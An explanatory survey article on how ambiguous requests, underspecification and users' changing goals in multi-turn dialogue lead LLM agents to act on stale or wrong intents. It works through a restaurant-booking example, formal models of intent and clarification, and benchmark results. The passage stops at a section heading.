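# How ambiguity and intent drift in multi-turn dialogue lead LLM agents to plan the wrong actions

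## Intent, ambiguity and planning in a dialogue

A language-model agent is a program that uses a language model to plan and take actions, such as calling a booking service, editing a file or clicking a button on a web page, whereas a simple chatbot only answers in text. The agent takes its goal from a conversation, but people seldom state a complete and final goal all at once. *A Survey on Multi-Turn Interaction Capabilities of Large Language Models* (Zhang, Dai et al., 2025) lists five common patterns: a vague request that needs clarifying, further details, new constraints, a revised request, and a lasting preference for a certain tone or style. People also withdraw conditions and talk about other things in between.

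The current intent, which some papers call the "active intent", is the goal and requirements that the user still holds at a given moment. An agent can act competently on a goal that the user never had or no longer has, for example by completing every step of a restaurant booking but for the wrong day. This happens partly because of how people talk and partly because of how agents plan.

### How an agent plans from a transcript

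Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* defines agents as language models "autonomously using tools in a loop". *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes this loop in OpenAI's coding agent Codex. The program first assembles a prompt from general instructions, descriptions of the available tools, some facts about the computer it runs on, and the user's message. The model then produces either a message to the user or a tool call. If it produces a tool call, the program runs the tool, appends the result to the prompt and queries the model again, possibly hundreds of times, until the model produces a message to the user. That message ends the turn, which consists of one user message and everything the agent does in response. When the user writes again, the program resends the earlier messages and tool calls with the new message at the end. Codex keeps its requests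 stateless, so the model's information about the conversation comes from what the program sends each time.

This text comes from several sources. The operator (the company or developer that deploys the agent) supplies standing instructions, the user makes requests, and tools return data. These can conflict. Anthropic's *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* (2026) reports cases where a single request to its coding agent included both an instruction to add documentation as appropriate and an instruction not to add comments. The model could generally work out what the user wanted, but needed more reasoning to do so.

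The basic loop keeps no separate record of what the user wants. Codex has a planning tool that lets the model write and update a list of steps, and other agents keep notes or to-do lists. But if the user moves a dinner from Thursday to another day, the steps planned for Thursday stay in the list until the model rewrites it. Developers can add an intent tracker, a component that keeps an explicit list of the requirements in force and updates it every turn. They then have to decide how strongly this record should constrain the agent. *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* (2026) compares a checklist in the prompt, directives issued at each turn, and a gate that blocks actions contradicting the record. Without a tracker, the model has to infer the current intent from the transcript each time it acts. If the agent passes part of the job to another agent, the handoff message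 may be all that the second agent sees of the conversation.

The transcript also keeps old messages as new ones are added. In Codex, each new prompt in a conversation normally begins with the entire previous prompt, so that the provider can reuse earlier computation and long conversations cost less. Even when the working directory changes midway, Codex appends a message about the change and leaves the earlier message alone. A user's change of mind is also appended, and the old requirement stays in the transcript. When a conversation approaches the limit of what the model can read, Codex replaces it with a shorter version, but Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2026) point out in *When Users Change Their Minds* that a compressed history can preserve both an old value and its replacement.

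*Lost with a Map* (Dokme and Heck, 2026) tested whether eight models keep an organized record internally, even though the program does not, using recorded dialogues about restaurants, hotels and similar services. The researchers trained simple classifiers to read information from the models' internal activations. Just before the model acted, the classifiers could tell fairly well which service the user was discussing and which details they had constrained. However, they identified the exact values with only 18–31% accuracy at that point, compared with 96–99% at the place where the user had stated them. After a user changed a value, the classifiers could still read both the old and the new one, each at the place where the user had mentioned it.

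A readable value need not affect behaviour, so Dokme and Heck also blocked the models' access to one mention or the other and measured how far their preference between the two values moved. Right after the change, all eight models depended more on the new mention. Four turns later, four of them depended more on the old one, and in the other four the difference was no longer statistically significant. The eight models are modest by the standards of late 2026, and size helped a good deal. In a test where the model had to pick the valid value in both of two nearly identical dialogues, success ranged from 3% for a small model to 72% for one about ten times larger. Stronger models may therefore select the right value far more often, but they would still have to select it from a history that contains both.

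### Dialogue systems with an explicit state

Older task-oriented systems kept a record of the user's request, which a bare language-model agent lacks. *Frame-Based Dialogue Systems* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) traces the design to GUS, a 1977 travel-planning program. GUS represented the task as a frame, a table of slots such as origin, destination and date, each with a set of possible values. The simplest systems asked questions until every slot was full, then queried a database. The design dominated industry for over thirty years and reached phone assistants such as Siri around 2010. More developed versions used a dialogue state tracker to update the whole table after every turn, so a request for somewhere cheap, then one for Thai food downtown, left the price, food and area slots all filled. Designers could also provide for a user who dropped the task. *Planning for Goal-Oriented Dialogue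 Systems* (Muise, Chakraborti and colleagues, 2019) describes a system in which the question "Where are you going?" had three listed outcomes: a valid place, an unrecognised answer, and a user who no longer wanted to travel.

An explicit table could still hold the wrong entries. *The Second Dialog State Tracking Challenge* (Henderson, Thomson and Williams, 2014) describes a contest using recorded telephone calls about restaurants, in which each slot held a value, "Dontcare" or "None" at every turn. The user's goal changed in about 40% of the calls, largely because the organisers gave paid callers tasks designed to produce such changes. One baseline tracker replaced a value only when a new one had higher confidence. It had the user's full set of constraints right 61.9% of the time, against 71.9% for a baseline with a simple model of changing goals and 78.4% for the best entry. Systems were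 thus keeping outdated requirements well before LLM agents existed. Developers could inspect the table for such mistakes, but they had to define every slot in advance, which limited the range of tasks.

### A restaurant booking in seven turns

Suppose a user arranges a dinner through an agent that can search for restaurants and book tables. The right-hand column below shows what a perfect tracker would contain.

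| Turn | What the user does | Requirements in force afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Asks for a restaurant in the town centre for Thursday evening | Find: centre, Thursday evening |
| 2 | Adds that one guest is vegan, so the place must serve vegan dishes | Find: centre, Thursday evening, vegan dishes |
| 3 | Asks whether parking in the centre is easy at night | No change |
| 4 | Moves the dinner to Friday | Find: centre, Friday evening, vegan dishes |
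| 5 | Reports that the vegan guest has cancelled and drops the condition | Find: centre, Friday evening |
| 6 | Tells the agent to book "the Italian place" at eight | Book: an Italian restaurant, centre, Friday, 8 p.m. |
| 7 | Answers the agent's questions: Lido, for four | Book: Lido, Friday, 8 p.m., four people |

After turn 5, the agent searches again and lists two Italian restaurants: Casa Nina, which has a vegan menu, and Lido, which does not. The right final action is a single call to the booking service for a table for four at Lido on Friday at eight, with no dietary note.

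At turn 6 the user has not mentioned the number of guests. This is underspecification, which means the request leaves out a detail that changes which action is right. An agent that assumes a party of two and books at once gets the wrong table. The user has not mentioned a window seat either, but the agent can safely choose if nobody cares about that. A wrong guess can also affect later turns. *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (2026) describes an earlier finding that models make premature assumptions and then keep them, so that later answers move away from what the user meant.

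A request is ambiguous when one can read it in two or more ways that call for different actions, as with "the Italian place". If the agent guesses wrong there, it books Casa Nina. *SHIELDA* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2025), a catalogue of agent failures drawn from 55 studies, separates an unclear goal from an unclear referent. When a music student tells a tutoring agent "this is too slow", the student may mean the playback or the pace of the lessons, so the goal is unclear. Someone who says "click this button" on a page full of buttons has a clear goal, but the agent can't tell which button they mean. Similarly, our user clearly wants a table, but could mean either of two restaurants. In all these cases the words so far fit more than one specific goal, and the agent needs either more evidence or an answer from the user. Formal models of intent make this situation precise.

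Intent drift is a change in what the user wants during the dialogue. Turn 4 replaces a requirement and turn 5 withdraws one. In turn 2, the agent only learns more about an unchanged goal, at least if the user knew about the vegan guest from the start. *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent* (Tack, Laban and Neville, 2026) makes the same distinction with its own restaurant search, where "I am vegan" reveals a detail and a move from New York to Brooklyn revises one. In a real conversation, an observer often cannot tell whether a user had a condition in mind all along. The distinction matters for the agent because a new detail only requires adding information, while a revision also requires removing something old.

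When the old requirement is not removed, the result is a stale-intent error, an action or answer shaped by a requirement that the user has replaced or withdrawn. Booking Thursday is the obvious case. The error is less obvious if the agent skips the new search after turn 5 and keeps the shortlist it made under the vegan condition. Casa Nina is the only Italian restaurant on that list, so "the Italian place" no longer looks ambiguous, and the agent books it without asking which restaurant the user means. The booking itself does not mention the vegan condition. Zhang and colleagues describe how plans and conclusions derived from an obsolete requirement can remain after the requirement itself is gone.

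A change that the user considers but never makes can cause similar errors. *You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who is buying four bags, considers buying two instead, and decides against it. The correct total is still $300, and an answer of $150 would treat the rejected idea as a change to the order.

Papers use "intent drift" both for the user's change and for the agent's failure to follow it, sometimes within the same text. Zhang and colleagues define it as the failure, yet they also label dialogues "drift" whenever the user's requirements change, regardless of what the agent does next. The two need separate names because the change can happen without the failure. If a user moves a dinner to Friday and the agent books Friday, the user's intent has changed but neither has made a mistake.

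The parking question at turn 3 is a side topic, meaning that it does not change the task. An agent that treats it as a requirement may rule out Lido because it has no car park. The wording alone does not always show whether a question is a side topic or a requirement, since another user might ask the same question because she will not come unless she can park.

Turn 6 also contains a task switch, in which the user moves to a different task but keeps some details of the earlier one. Here the user goes from finding a restaurant to booking one, still in the town centre and on Friday. The agent can err by returning another list of restaurants, or by treating the booking as unrelated to the search and losing the day. Sinha, Steck and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Continuity*, study the related problem of telling a user who refines a request from one who pivots to a new topic. They report that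 models often miss the pivot and carry over irrelevant context.

### Incapacity, and leaving a goal that has not changed

An agent may book the wrong day because it misunderstood the user, or because it knew the user wanted Friday but could not operate the restaurant's calendar. Zhou and colleagues would place the second failure in the execution phase, along with misclicks and broken tools, whereas an ambiguous goal causes errors in the planning phase. Both failures produce the same wrong booking, so experimenters need a comparison to distinguish them.

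The usual comparison is the single-turn condition, which gives the agent the whole final task in one message. An agent that books Lido correctly from a complete request but regularly fails after the seven turns is able to book. In tests by Tack and colleagues, for instance, OpenAI's GPT 5.5 solved 99.0% of school mathematics problems in the single-turn condition and 80.5% when it reached the same problems through six changes. To check whether the revised version of a task was simply harder than the original, Chen and colleagues stated both versions outright. Eight models solved 91.7% of the originals and 90.9% of the revised tasks.

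That rules out inability to do the task as the main cause, but it doesn't show that stale requirements are to blame, because a dialogue is also longer than a single message and scatters the information. Separating these causes requires further controls, such as dialogues of equal length in which nothing changes. Most of the experiments also replace the person with a simulated user, a program that is usually another language model. Researchers can then specify the true intent at every turn, but the simulated changes of mind are tidier than those of real people.

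An agent can also stray from a goal that the user has kept. *Drift No More?* (2025) uses "drift" in this sense, which adds to the confusion over the word. In the paper, models had to follow fixed constraints, including a word limit, while later messages pushed them toward conflicting styles. In one example, the small model LLaMA-3.1-8B exceeded the limit in turns 2 and 3, while GPT-4.1 kept to it. After a reminder of the original constraints at turn 4, the small model complied again.

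Such a reminder, or recap, restates the requirements given so far. In the restaurant booking, a recap of the original request would make things worse because it would bring back Thursday. The two failures need opposite corrections, and the boundary between them is less clear than in the experiment, where the first constraints were by definition the true goal throughout. A real user who sets a word limit and later asks for a more elaborate style may want both, or may no longer care about the limit.

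## Why a conversation may not determine the user's goal

Because the same words can fit different goals, formal accounts treat the user's goal as a hidden state, which the agent never sees directly.

### The goal as a hidden state

Tack and colleagues model the conversation as a partially observable Markov decision process, the standard mathematical model of acting repeatedly without seeing the whole situation. At each turn, the user has an intent and writes a message that expresses only what has changed in it. The agent sees this message and the history, then acts. A reward measures how well the action fits the user's current intent, which may change before the next turn.

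They write the intent at turn t as Iₜ = (fₜ, Cₜ, Cₜʳᵉᵛ, yₜ). Here fₜ is the task, such as finding a restaurant, and Cₜ is the set of its arguments, meaning the task's details and their current values. Cₜʳᵉᵛ is the part of Cₜ that the user has revealed, and yₜ is the correct answer. After turn 1 of the restaurant booking, the task is "find" and the revealed arguments are the town centre and Thursday evening. The full set may also contain a vegan menu that the user hasn't mentioned yet.

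Three transitions can change this state. In a reveal, the user reveals more of the arguments, but the task and its arguments stay the same. In a revision, the task and the number of revealed arguments stay the same, but at least one value changes. In a switch, the task changes, but any arguments that the old and new tasks share keep their values.

An agent should treat old messages differently depending on whether the user is revealing a fixed intent or revising it. If the intent is fixed, every message is evidence about it, so the agent can combine the evidence from all of them. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh et al., 2026) describes an assistant that does this. The assistant starts with a prior probability for each possible intent and multiplies it by the probability that a user with that intent would have written each message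 so far. This calculation assumes that the user has had one intent from the start.

When the user has changed their mind, that product gives the wrong result. Suppose the agent initially considers Thursday and Friday equally likely, and users name the wrong day by mistake 1% of the time. (The probabilities and prices in the booking examples are invented for illustration.) The user writes "Thursday" and later "Friday". Multiplying gives 0.99 × 0.01 for Thursday and 0.01 × 0.99 for Friday, which is a tie, because the agent has treated a change of mind as two conflicting reports about one fixed day. If the agent instead allows a 10% chance that the user changed the day between the two messages, the probability of Friday is about 92%. The agent can give the later message more weight than the earlier one only if it allows for some chance that the user changed their mind.

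### Edits to a set of requirements

Zhang and colleagues use a simpler description, in which the intent is a set G of separate requirements and the user edits the set:

- Add(g): the new set is G ∪ {g}.
- Delete(g): the new set is G without g.
- Replace(g, g′): the new set is G without g, plus g′.

Applying the edits in order gives the current intent. These edits do not correspond exactly to the three transitions above. When the user drops the vegan condition at turn 5, she makes a deletion, which none of the transitions covers because a revision keeps the number of revealed arguments constant. Also, "add" does not distinguish a detail the user had in mind all along from one she has just thought of.

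Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLMs on Conversational Text-to-SQL under Chain Ambiguity and Intent Drift*, define a test for intent drift in systems that translate ordinary questions into database queries. For each version of the user's request, they take the correct query and extract its set of commitments, S, such as the filters, the columns to return, the sorting and any limit on the number of rows. The intent has drifted when at least one earlier commitment is missing from the later set, written S(before) ⊄ S(after). New commitments alone do not count as drift. They distinguish three kinds of drift: a filter gets a new value, one or more filters disappear, or the user wants different output from the same filters.

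| Turn | What changes | Transition | Edit | Earlier requirement missing? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Vegan dishes | Reveal | Add | No |
| 4 | Thursday becomes Friday | Revision | Replace | Yes, Thursday |
| 5 | Vegan condition dropped | None fits | Delete | Yes, vegan dishes |
| 6 | Finding becomes booking | Switch | Replace, if the set includes the task | Yes, if the set includes the task |

The test compares the form of the requirements but not how their meanings relate. It counts a change in the maximum price as drift whether the user lowers it from £50 to £30 or raises it from £30 to £50, because the old filter is gone in both cases. If the user lowers the limit, an agent that obeyed both limits would make no mistake, since every restaurant under £30 is also under £50. Raising the limit is riskier because a leftover £30 limit would hide restaurants that the user now accepts. The test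 also requires the correct queries before and after the change, which the researchers have because they constructed the dialogues, but a deployed agent does not.

### Inferring the goal and carrying it out

*Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* splits an agent's performance into two parts, inferring the intent and executing it:

P(response | dialogue) = Σ P(response | intent) × P(intent | dialogue)

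The sum runs over all the intents the agent might infer. Suppose the user wants Lido at turn 6, ignoring the number of guests. The agent reads "the Italian place" as Lido 60% of the time, as Casa Nina 30% of the time, and as "either will do" 10% of the time. Once it settles on a reading, it uses the booking service correctly 95% of the time. If it thinks either restaurant will do, it picks Lido half the time.

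| Agent's reading | Chance of this reading | Chance that it then books Lido | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lido | 0.60 | 0.95 | 0.570 |
| Casa Nina | 0.30 | 0 | 0 |
| Either | 0.10 | 0.475 | 0.048 |
| Total | | | 0.618 |

The agent books the right restaurant about 62% of the time, compared with 95% if the user had named Lido in a complete request. Operating the booking service without errors would raise the 62% only to 65%, while inferring the user's goal without errors would raise it to 95%. In the "either" row, the agent can take the right action even after misreading the user, so the number of correct bookings slightly overstates how often it understood the user.

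### Whether a larger model can close the gap

*Intent Mismatch* claims that larger models or better training alone cannot solve the problem of inferring a user's intent. Users compress complex wishes into short, vague messages that omit details, so the model falls back on what an average user would want. According to the paper, a larger model learns this average more precisely but gets no closer to what the particular user wants.

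When a conversation neither states nor implies a detail, there is a limit to how often any model can guess it correctly. Suppose that half of the people who would write the same messages want a table for two, and the rest want various other sizes. The best guess is two, and it is wrong half the time however large the model is. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, make the same point about "book a flight to London", which leaves out the budget, the departure time and the user's tolerance for layovers. They conclude that the agent must ask. The limit applies to guessing, and a more capable model might still be better at noticing that something is missing and asking about it.

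The argument does not apply when the user has fully stated their goal. By turn 7 of the booking, the messages specify the restaurant, day, time and number of guests, so any remaining uncertainty comes from the agent. The paper doesn't distinguish the agent's uncertainty from ambiguity in the text. It starts with the model's probability of inferring an intent, then argues about how ambiguous the text is, as if the two were the same quantity.

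The paper's main empirical support also comes from dialogues that contain the information needed to determine the user's goal. The paper reanalyses an earlier benchmark and reports that the relative loss in performance was about the same for models of different sizes. But that benchmark was made by cutting complete instructions into pieces, checking that the pieces together meant the same as the original, and revealing them one by one. The paper notes that the model usually has access to the facts. A similar loss across model sizes under these conditions suggests a weakness that the models share.

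Chen and colleagues found this weakness even when no information was missing. They wrote a single message that stated a complete task, then a proposed change, then the user's rejection of that change. The correct answer stayed the same, but average accuracy across eight models fell by 7.5 percentage points.

Model size has an uneven effect on these errors. Tack and colleagues compared three sizes of GPT 5.4 on school mathematics. All three did almost equally well on fully stated problems, but when the intent changed during the dialogue, the smallest got much worse than the two larger ones, which stayed close to each other. Newer models weren't consistently better either. After six changes of intent, GPT 5.1 and 5.2 solved 82.0% and 83.0% of the problems, slightly more than GPT 5.5. More reasoning barely helped GPT 5.1. On database queries, Liu and colleagues found larger models only two to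 three points better.

Targeted training had a clearer effect. In a small trial by Tack and colleagues, fewer than 50 training steps raised a 4-billion-parameter model's score on evolving problems from 64% to 76%. A method by Chen and colleagues raised scores by an average of 10.81 points across four models. Training adds no information to the test dialogues, so these models must have been failing to use details that were already there. This contradicts the claim that better training cannot help, at least when the user's goal is fully stated.

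### Whether the history still matters once the goal is known

The decomposition assumes that once the intent is known, the rest of the dialogue has no effect on the response, an assumption *Intent Mismatch* states explicitly. Without it, the execution term becomes P(response | intent, dialogue), and how well an agent carries out a goal can depend on the conversation that led to that goal.

An agent that acts in the world needs to depend on the conversation history to some extent. Suppose it had already reserved a table for Thursday before the user moved the dinner to Friday. It now needs to cancel that table and book a new one, and it may know about the reservation only from the history. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues allow for this by including the state of the outside world in their model along with the conversation. With a mathematics problem, nothing outside the text has changed, so a full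 statement of the problem should be enough.

In practice, knowing the user's current intent is not enough. Zhang and colleagues and Tack and colleagues gave agents the exact current intent alongside the old dialogue, and the agents still did worse than in the single-turn condition. In the booking example, if the old messages lowered the chance of correct execution from 95% to 80%, even an agent that always inferred the right intent would succeed only 80% of the time.

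A model may also fail the tests with supplied intent because it infers the wrong intent even when the prompt states the correct one. For example, if the prompt contains an old "Thursday" and a restated "Friday", the model may still infer that the user wants Thursday. The tests can't distinguish this failure of inference from poor execution.

A different measurement by Tack and colleagues suggests that the difficulty lies in inferring intent, at least for school mathematics. They asked GPT 5.1 to state the user's current intent after every turn. In dialogues with two revisions, its statements were right 96% of the time and it solved 96.5% of the problems. In dialogues with two switches, those figures fell to 82% and 87.0%. One would expect them to fall together if most failures came from misunderstanding the request. The independence assumption may be a reasonable approximation for school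 mathematics but a poor one for agents with a long record of actions.

### When the agent should ask

An agent that cannot infer a detail can ask for it, but every question takes some of the user's time. Let p be the probability that the agent's best reading is wrong, L the loss from acting on a wrong reading, and c the loss from asking a question. Acting at once has an expected loss of p × L. If the answer settles the matter, asking has a loss of only c. The agent should therefore ask when p × L > c, or equivalently when p > c/L.

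Given the beliefs in the table above, the agent prefers Lido. This choice is wrong with probability 0.30, which excludes users who would accept either restaurant, because they lose nothing. Answering a question takes time that the user values at £1.

If the restaurant allows free cancellation, correcting a wrong booking might cost the user £2 worth of time. The expected cost of acting is then 0.30 × £2 = £0.60, which is less than the £1 cost of asking, so the agent should book Lido and tell the user what it has booked. If the restaurant takes a non-refundable deposit of £80, the expected cost is 0.30 × £80 = £24 and the agent should ask. It should ask even if it is 98% sure, because asking is worthwhile whenever the chance of error is above 1.25%.

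Free cancellation only helps if the user notices the mistake. Suppose a wrong booking costs £2 when the user notices it, but one user in ten overlooks the confirmation and spends the evening at the wrong restaurant, which costs £40. A wrong booking then costs 0.9 × £2 + 0.1 × £40 = £5.80 on average. With a 0.30 chance of a wrong booking, the expected cost of not asking is 0.30 × £5.80 = £1.74, so the agent should now ask before making the booking with free cancellation too.

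This rule is a simple case of the value of information, an idea that *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) traces to work by Lindley in 1956 and Howard in 1966. Dong and colleagues give the general form for language-model agents. The agent first calculates the expected benefit of its best action now. Then, for each possible answer to a question, it finds the best action and that action's expected benefit, and it averages these benefits according to how likely the answers are. The value of the question is this average minus the expected benefit of acting now, and the agent asks only if that value exceeds the burden of asking.

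A question can reduce uncertainty without helping the agent choose what to do. If the agent would book the same table whatever the user said about window seats, it has no reason to ask about them. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues compared a value-of-information method with two methods that try to reduce uncertainty. On ambiguous questions with GPT-5.4-mini, the two uncertainty-reducing methods gave answers of similar quality but asked 1.3 to 2.8 times as many clarifying questions. When users could correct a wrong answer afterwards, the value-of-information method also relied on those corrections and asked fewer questions.

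In both papers, the language model estimates the probabilities itself by proposing possible intents, weighing them, and simulating the user's answers. If these estimates are wrong, the rule leads to the wrong decision. For example, an agent still working from the old vegan shortlist would estimate p as close to zero and book Casa Nina without asking, even with an £80 deposit at stake.

The user's answer may also be wrong. *CAPTURE* (2026), which studies agents that must tell real changes in preference from tampered memories, adds the error rate of the answer to the cost of asking. With an £80 deposit and a 5% chance of a mistaken answer, the break-even point in the restaurant example rises from 1.25% to 6.25%. This assumes that the agent relies only on the answer. It can sometimes do better by combining the answer with what it already knew.

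How disruptive a question is depends on what else the user is doing. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) considers several tasks that share one person's attention. An agent that searches for a missing detail itself leaves the person free to help with other tasks. If it does ask, it can keep working while it waits for an answer.

Sometimes one question is not enough to determine the user's goal. Liu and colleagues describe "chain ambiguity", where a second question depends on the answer to the first. In one of their examples, a request may concern either money or tenure, and whether to exclude refunds only matters if it concerns money. They identify such cases by checking whether the second question would disappear or change if the user had answered the first differently. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues' method looks only one question ahead, so it can undervalue a question that is useful mainly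 because it makes the next one possible.

*DiscoverLLM* (2026) describes people who form their goal during the conversation, whereas everything so far assumes that they start with one. A user may begin by asking for a poem that "includes an animal" and end up wanting a haiku with a tabby cat. Asking what type of pet they want won't help if they haven't thought of a cat yet, but seeing an example might help them recognise what they want. The hidden state, here the user's goal, is then incomplete, and the agent's suggestions help to form it.

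### Whether training rewards guessing

*Intent Mismatch* argues that a model's early assumptions are a rational result of its training. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare responses and the model learns to produce the kind they prefer. If they prefer an immediate attempt to an evasive reply, the model learns to fill gaps in the request with assumptions.

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025), the main source for the underlying argument, is about factual questions. It compares models to students in an exam. If a correct answer earns one point and both a wrong answer and "I don't know" earn zero, guessing earns a model that is 30% sure an average of 0.3 points, while admitting uncertainty earns none. Models optimised for such tests therefore learn to guess. Kalai and colleagues want to change how the benchmarks that dominate leaderboards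 are scored, and argue that adding more hallucination tests would not be enough.

The same reasoning applies to an unclear request if scoring stops after one response. At turn 6, booking Lido immediately succeeds 62% of the time, while asking a question scores zero because it books no table. If scoring continues until the user has answered and the agent has acted, asking leads to a 95% chance of success. *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback* (2024) argues that asking for details requires planning ahead, whereas single-turn training methods maximise the immediate reward. Its method compares whole conversations instead.

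Common ways of collecting feedback may strengthen the incentive. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) reports that developers normally collect a preference only on the final prompt of a conversation, so a useful question earlier in the conversation gets no rating of its own. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) reports that human raters often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones.

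Developers may be able to reward good questions without giving up helpfulness. In *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions* (2024), simulated users answer the model's question, and the preference label depends on whether the final answer fits what they meant. If asking first and answering directly do equally well, the direct answer is preferred, which discourages unnecessary questions. This suggests that the incentive to guess comes from scoring a response before the user has replied to it.

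Guessing can also be the right policy. *Intent Mismatch* points out that users typically expect a provisional answer and dislike repeated questions, and under the rule above, an answer that is quick to give and easy to correct is often better than a question. But this depends on the user correcting wrong assumptions, which the simulated users in the benchmark the paper studies don't do. An agent that has learned to make provisional guesses in text may also guess when it makes bookings or deletes files, where a correction may come too late.

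Confident errors may also have causes other than incentives. Alongside the incentive account, *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) cites a proof that no language model can avoid hallucination on all inputs, and the tendency of human raters to favour responses that agree with them. It also cites evidence that larger models are reasonably well calibrated on multiple-choice questions, meaning their confidence roughly matches how often they are right. If this extends to users' requests, a model may have some of the information it needs to decide when to ask for clarification, even if it doesn't use it.

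Nguyen-Hien and colleagues report that GPT-5.4-mini asked for very few clarifications when its reasoning effort was set above low, which fits the incentive account. They suggest that the model uses the extra reasoning to compose a better answer rather than to decide whether to ask. However, they did not vary how the model was trained, so their experiment cannot show that training incentives are the cause.

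The incentive account is also less convincing for stale-intent errors than for errors on ambiguous requests. In the single-message test by Chen and colleagues, the user stated the task and clearly rejected the change, so the model had nothing to ask about. Rewarding a model for asking better questions would not directly teach it to ignore the rejected proposal.

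## Experiments in which the task is disclosed piece by piece

A user whose goal never changes may still reveal it a little at a time. By the last message the conversation contains the whole task, so a model that combined everything the user had written would do as well as if it had received the task in one message. Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, tested 15 models this way and found that all of them did much worse. The paper first appeared in 2025 and won a best paper award at ICLR 2026, according to the web page for its code, Microsoft's *Lost in Conversation*. *Intent Mismatch* reanalysed its benchmark, and later experiments have reused its tasks.

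### Splitting an instruction

The researchers began with tasks that existing benchmarks state in a single message. One is a school problem about Jay, who makes 20 snowballs an hour for a fight with his sister, while two melt every 15 minutes. The problem asks how long he needs to reach 60. (Eight melt every hour, so the answer is five hours.)

The split version has five pieces, which the paper calls "shards". The first is only the question of how long it will be before Jay is ready. The other four add the fight with his sister, the rate of 20 snowballs an hour, the target of 60, and the melting. If the melting comes last, a model that answers one message too early will probably give three hours.

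To make the pieces, a language model marked the separate items of information in each instruction, and the researchers dropped instructions with fewer than three. The model then rewrote each item so that it made sense by itself and the order of the later pieces did not matter. To check that nothing had gone missing, the researchers ran the original instruction ten times, the pieces as a list ten times, and the list in shuffled order ten times. They discarded the instruction if either list scored below 80% of the original. Two of them then reviewed every remaining example by hand. This left 90 to 120 instructions for each of six tasks:

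- **Code:** write a Python function.
- **Database:** turn a question into a database query.
- **Actions:** write calls to a software service, for example to play 20 minutes of Taylor Swift.
- **Math:** solve a school word problem.
- **Data-to-text:** write a caption for a table.
- **Summary:** summarise about twenty documents, with citations.

The actions task is the closest to an agent's work, although the scoring only checks the calls against a reference answer.

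### The simulated user and the three conditions

The simulated user was GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model. It had access to all the pieces and the conversation so far, chose at most one piece to reveal in each turn, and reworded it to fit the conversation. For example, if the tested model asked whether any snowballs melt, the simulated user could reveal the piece about melting. Another component sorted each of the tested model's replies into one of seven types, such as a clarifying question or an answer attempt, and a scoring program checked the answer attempts. The conversation ended when an answer was correct or no pieces remained.

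The researchers scored the tested model on its best attempt, so it had several chances in a conversation but only one in the single-turn condition. They did not warn it that details would arrive gradually, because they wanted to see its default behaviour.

They compared three main conditions:

- **Full:** the original instruction in one message, to show whether the model can do the task.
- **Concatenated:** all the pieces in one message, as a bulleted list. This has the same rewritten wording as the conversation, so a low score here would mean that the rewriting had lost information or made the task harder.
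- **Piecemeal:** the pieces spread over several turns.

The 15 models ranged from the small Llama-3.1-8B to Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each attempted every instruction ten times in each of the three conditions, which produced more than 200,000 conversations. Two more conditions added recaps to the piecemeal conversation.

### How large the loss was

Every model scored lower on average in the piecemeal condition than in the full condition. With the concatenated list, however, models kept 95.1% of their score in the full condition, so the rewriting explains little of the loss. The researchers had already removed instructions that did badly as a list, which guaranteed part of that result.

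Splitting a task across several turns does not always hurt performance. In a side experiment, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini translated a German document about as well when it arrived two sentences at a time as when it arrived whole. Each new sentence leaves the earlier translation intact, whereas in the problem about Jay's snowballs, learning that snowballs melt changes the whole answer. Laban and colleagues expect performance to drop mainly in tasks where, as in the snowball problem, each new detail affects the entire solution.

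The paper's abstract gives an average drop of 39%, while its introduction describes a fall of 25 points, from 90% to 65%, which is a relative loss of only 28%. To get the 39%, the researchers divided the piecemeal score by the full score for each model and task, and these ratios average 61%. The scores themselves average about 66 out of 100 in the full condition and 40 in the piecemeal one. This fall is close to the introduction's 25 points, but the relative loss is larger because the starting score is much lower. Captions and summaries lower that starting score, since models average only about 36 on captions and 22 on summaries even with complete instructions.

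In one experiment, 31 instructions were each split into anywhere from two to eight pieces. GPT-4o became much less consistent even when an instruction was spread over only two messages. These instructions were more complex than average, so simpler requests might be less affected by being split in two.

### Aptitude and unreliability

A lower average could mean that a model can no longer do certain tasks, or that it does them only some of the time. To tell these apart, Laban and colleagues looked at how the scores for one instruction varied over its ten runs. With S as the set of those scores, they define

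- aptitude: A = 90th percentile of S
- unreliability: U = 90th percentile of S − 10th percentile of S

Aptitude describes performance on a good run, and unreliability is the gap between a good run and a bad one. The researchers calculate both for each instruction and average them across instructions.

They illustrate this with ten instructions and ten runs of each. Suppose a model averages 90% in the full condition and 60% in the piecemeal one. The same fall can come about in quite different ways:

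| Results over ten runs of each instruction | Average | Aptitude | Unreliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full: solves nine instructions every time, one never | 90 | 90 | 0 |
| Piecemeal, fewer tasks within reach: solves six every time, four never | 60 | 60 | 0 |
| Piecemeal, erratic results: solves nine in six or seven runs out of ten, one never | 60 | 90 | 90 |

The real results were closer to the last row. Average aptitude fell by 16% and unreliability rose by 112%, so good and bad runs of the same instruction differed by about 50 points. A request that failed in one conversation could have worked in another with the same model.

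These measures are coarse when an answer is either right or wrong. Aptitude and unreliability are both 100 whether a model solves an instruction in two runs out of ten or in eight. The small loss in aptitude therefore shows that models still succeeded occasionally, but they may have failed most of the time.

Lowering the temperature, the setting that controls randomness in a model's output, did not solve the problem. At a temperature of zero, GPT-4o's unreliability was only 2.8 points with full instructions, but it stayed around 30 points in piecemeal conversations, even when the simulated user's temperature was also zero. Some randomness remains at that setting, and a slightly different early reply can change the rest of the conversation.

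### Early answers and what follows from them

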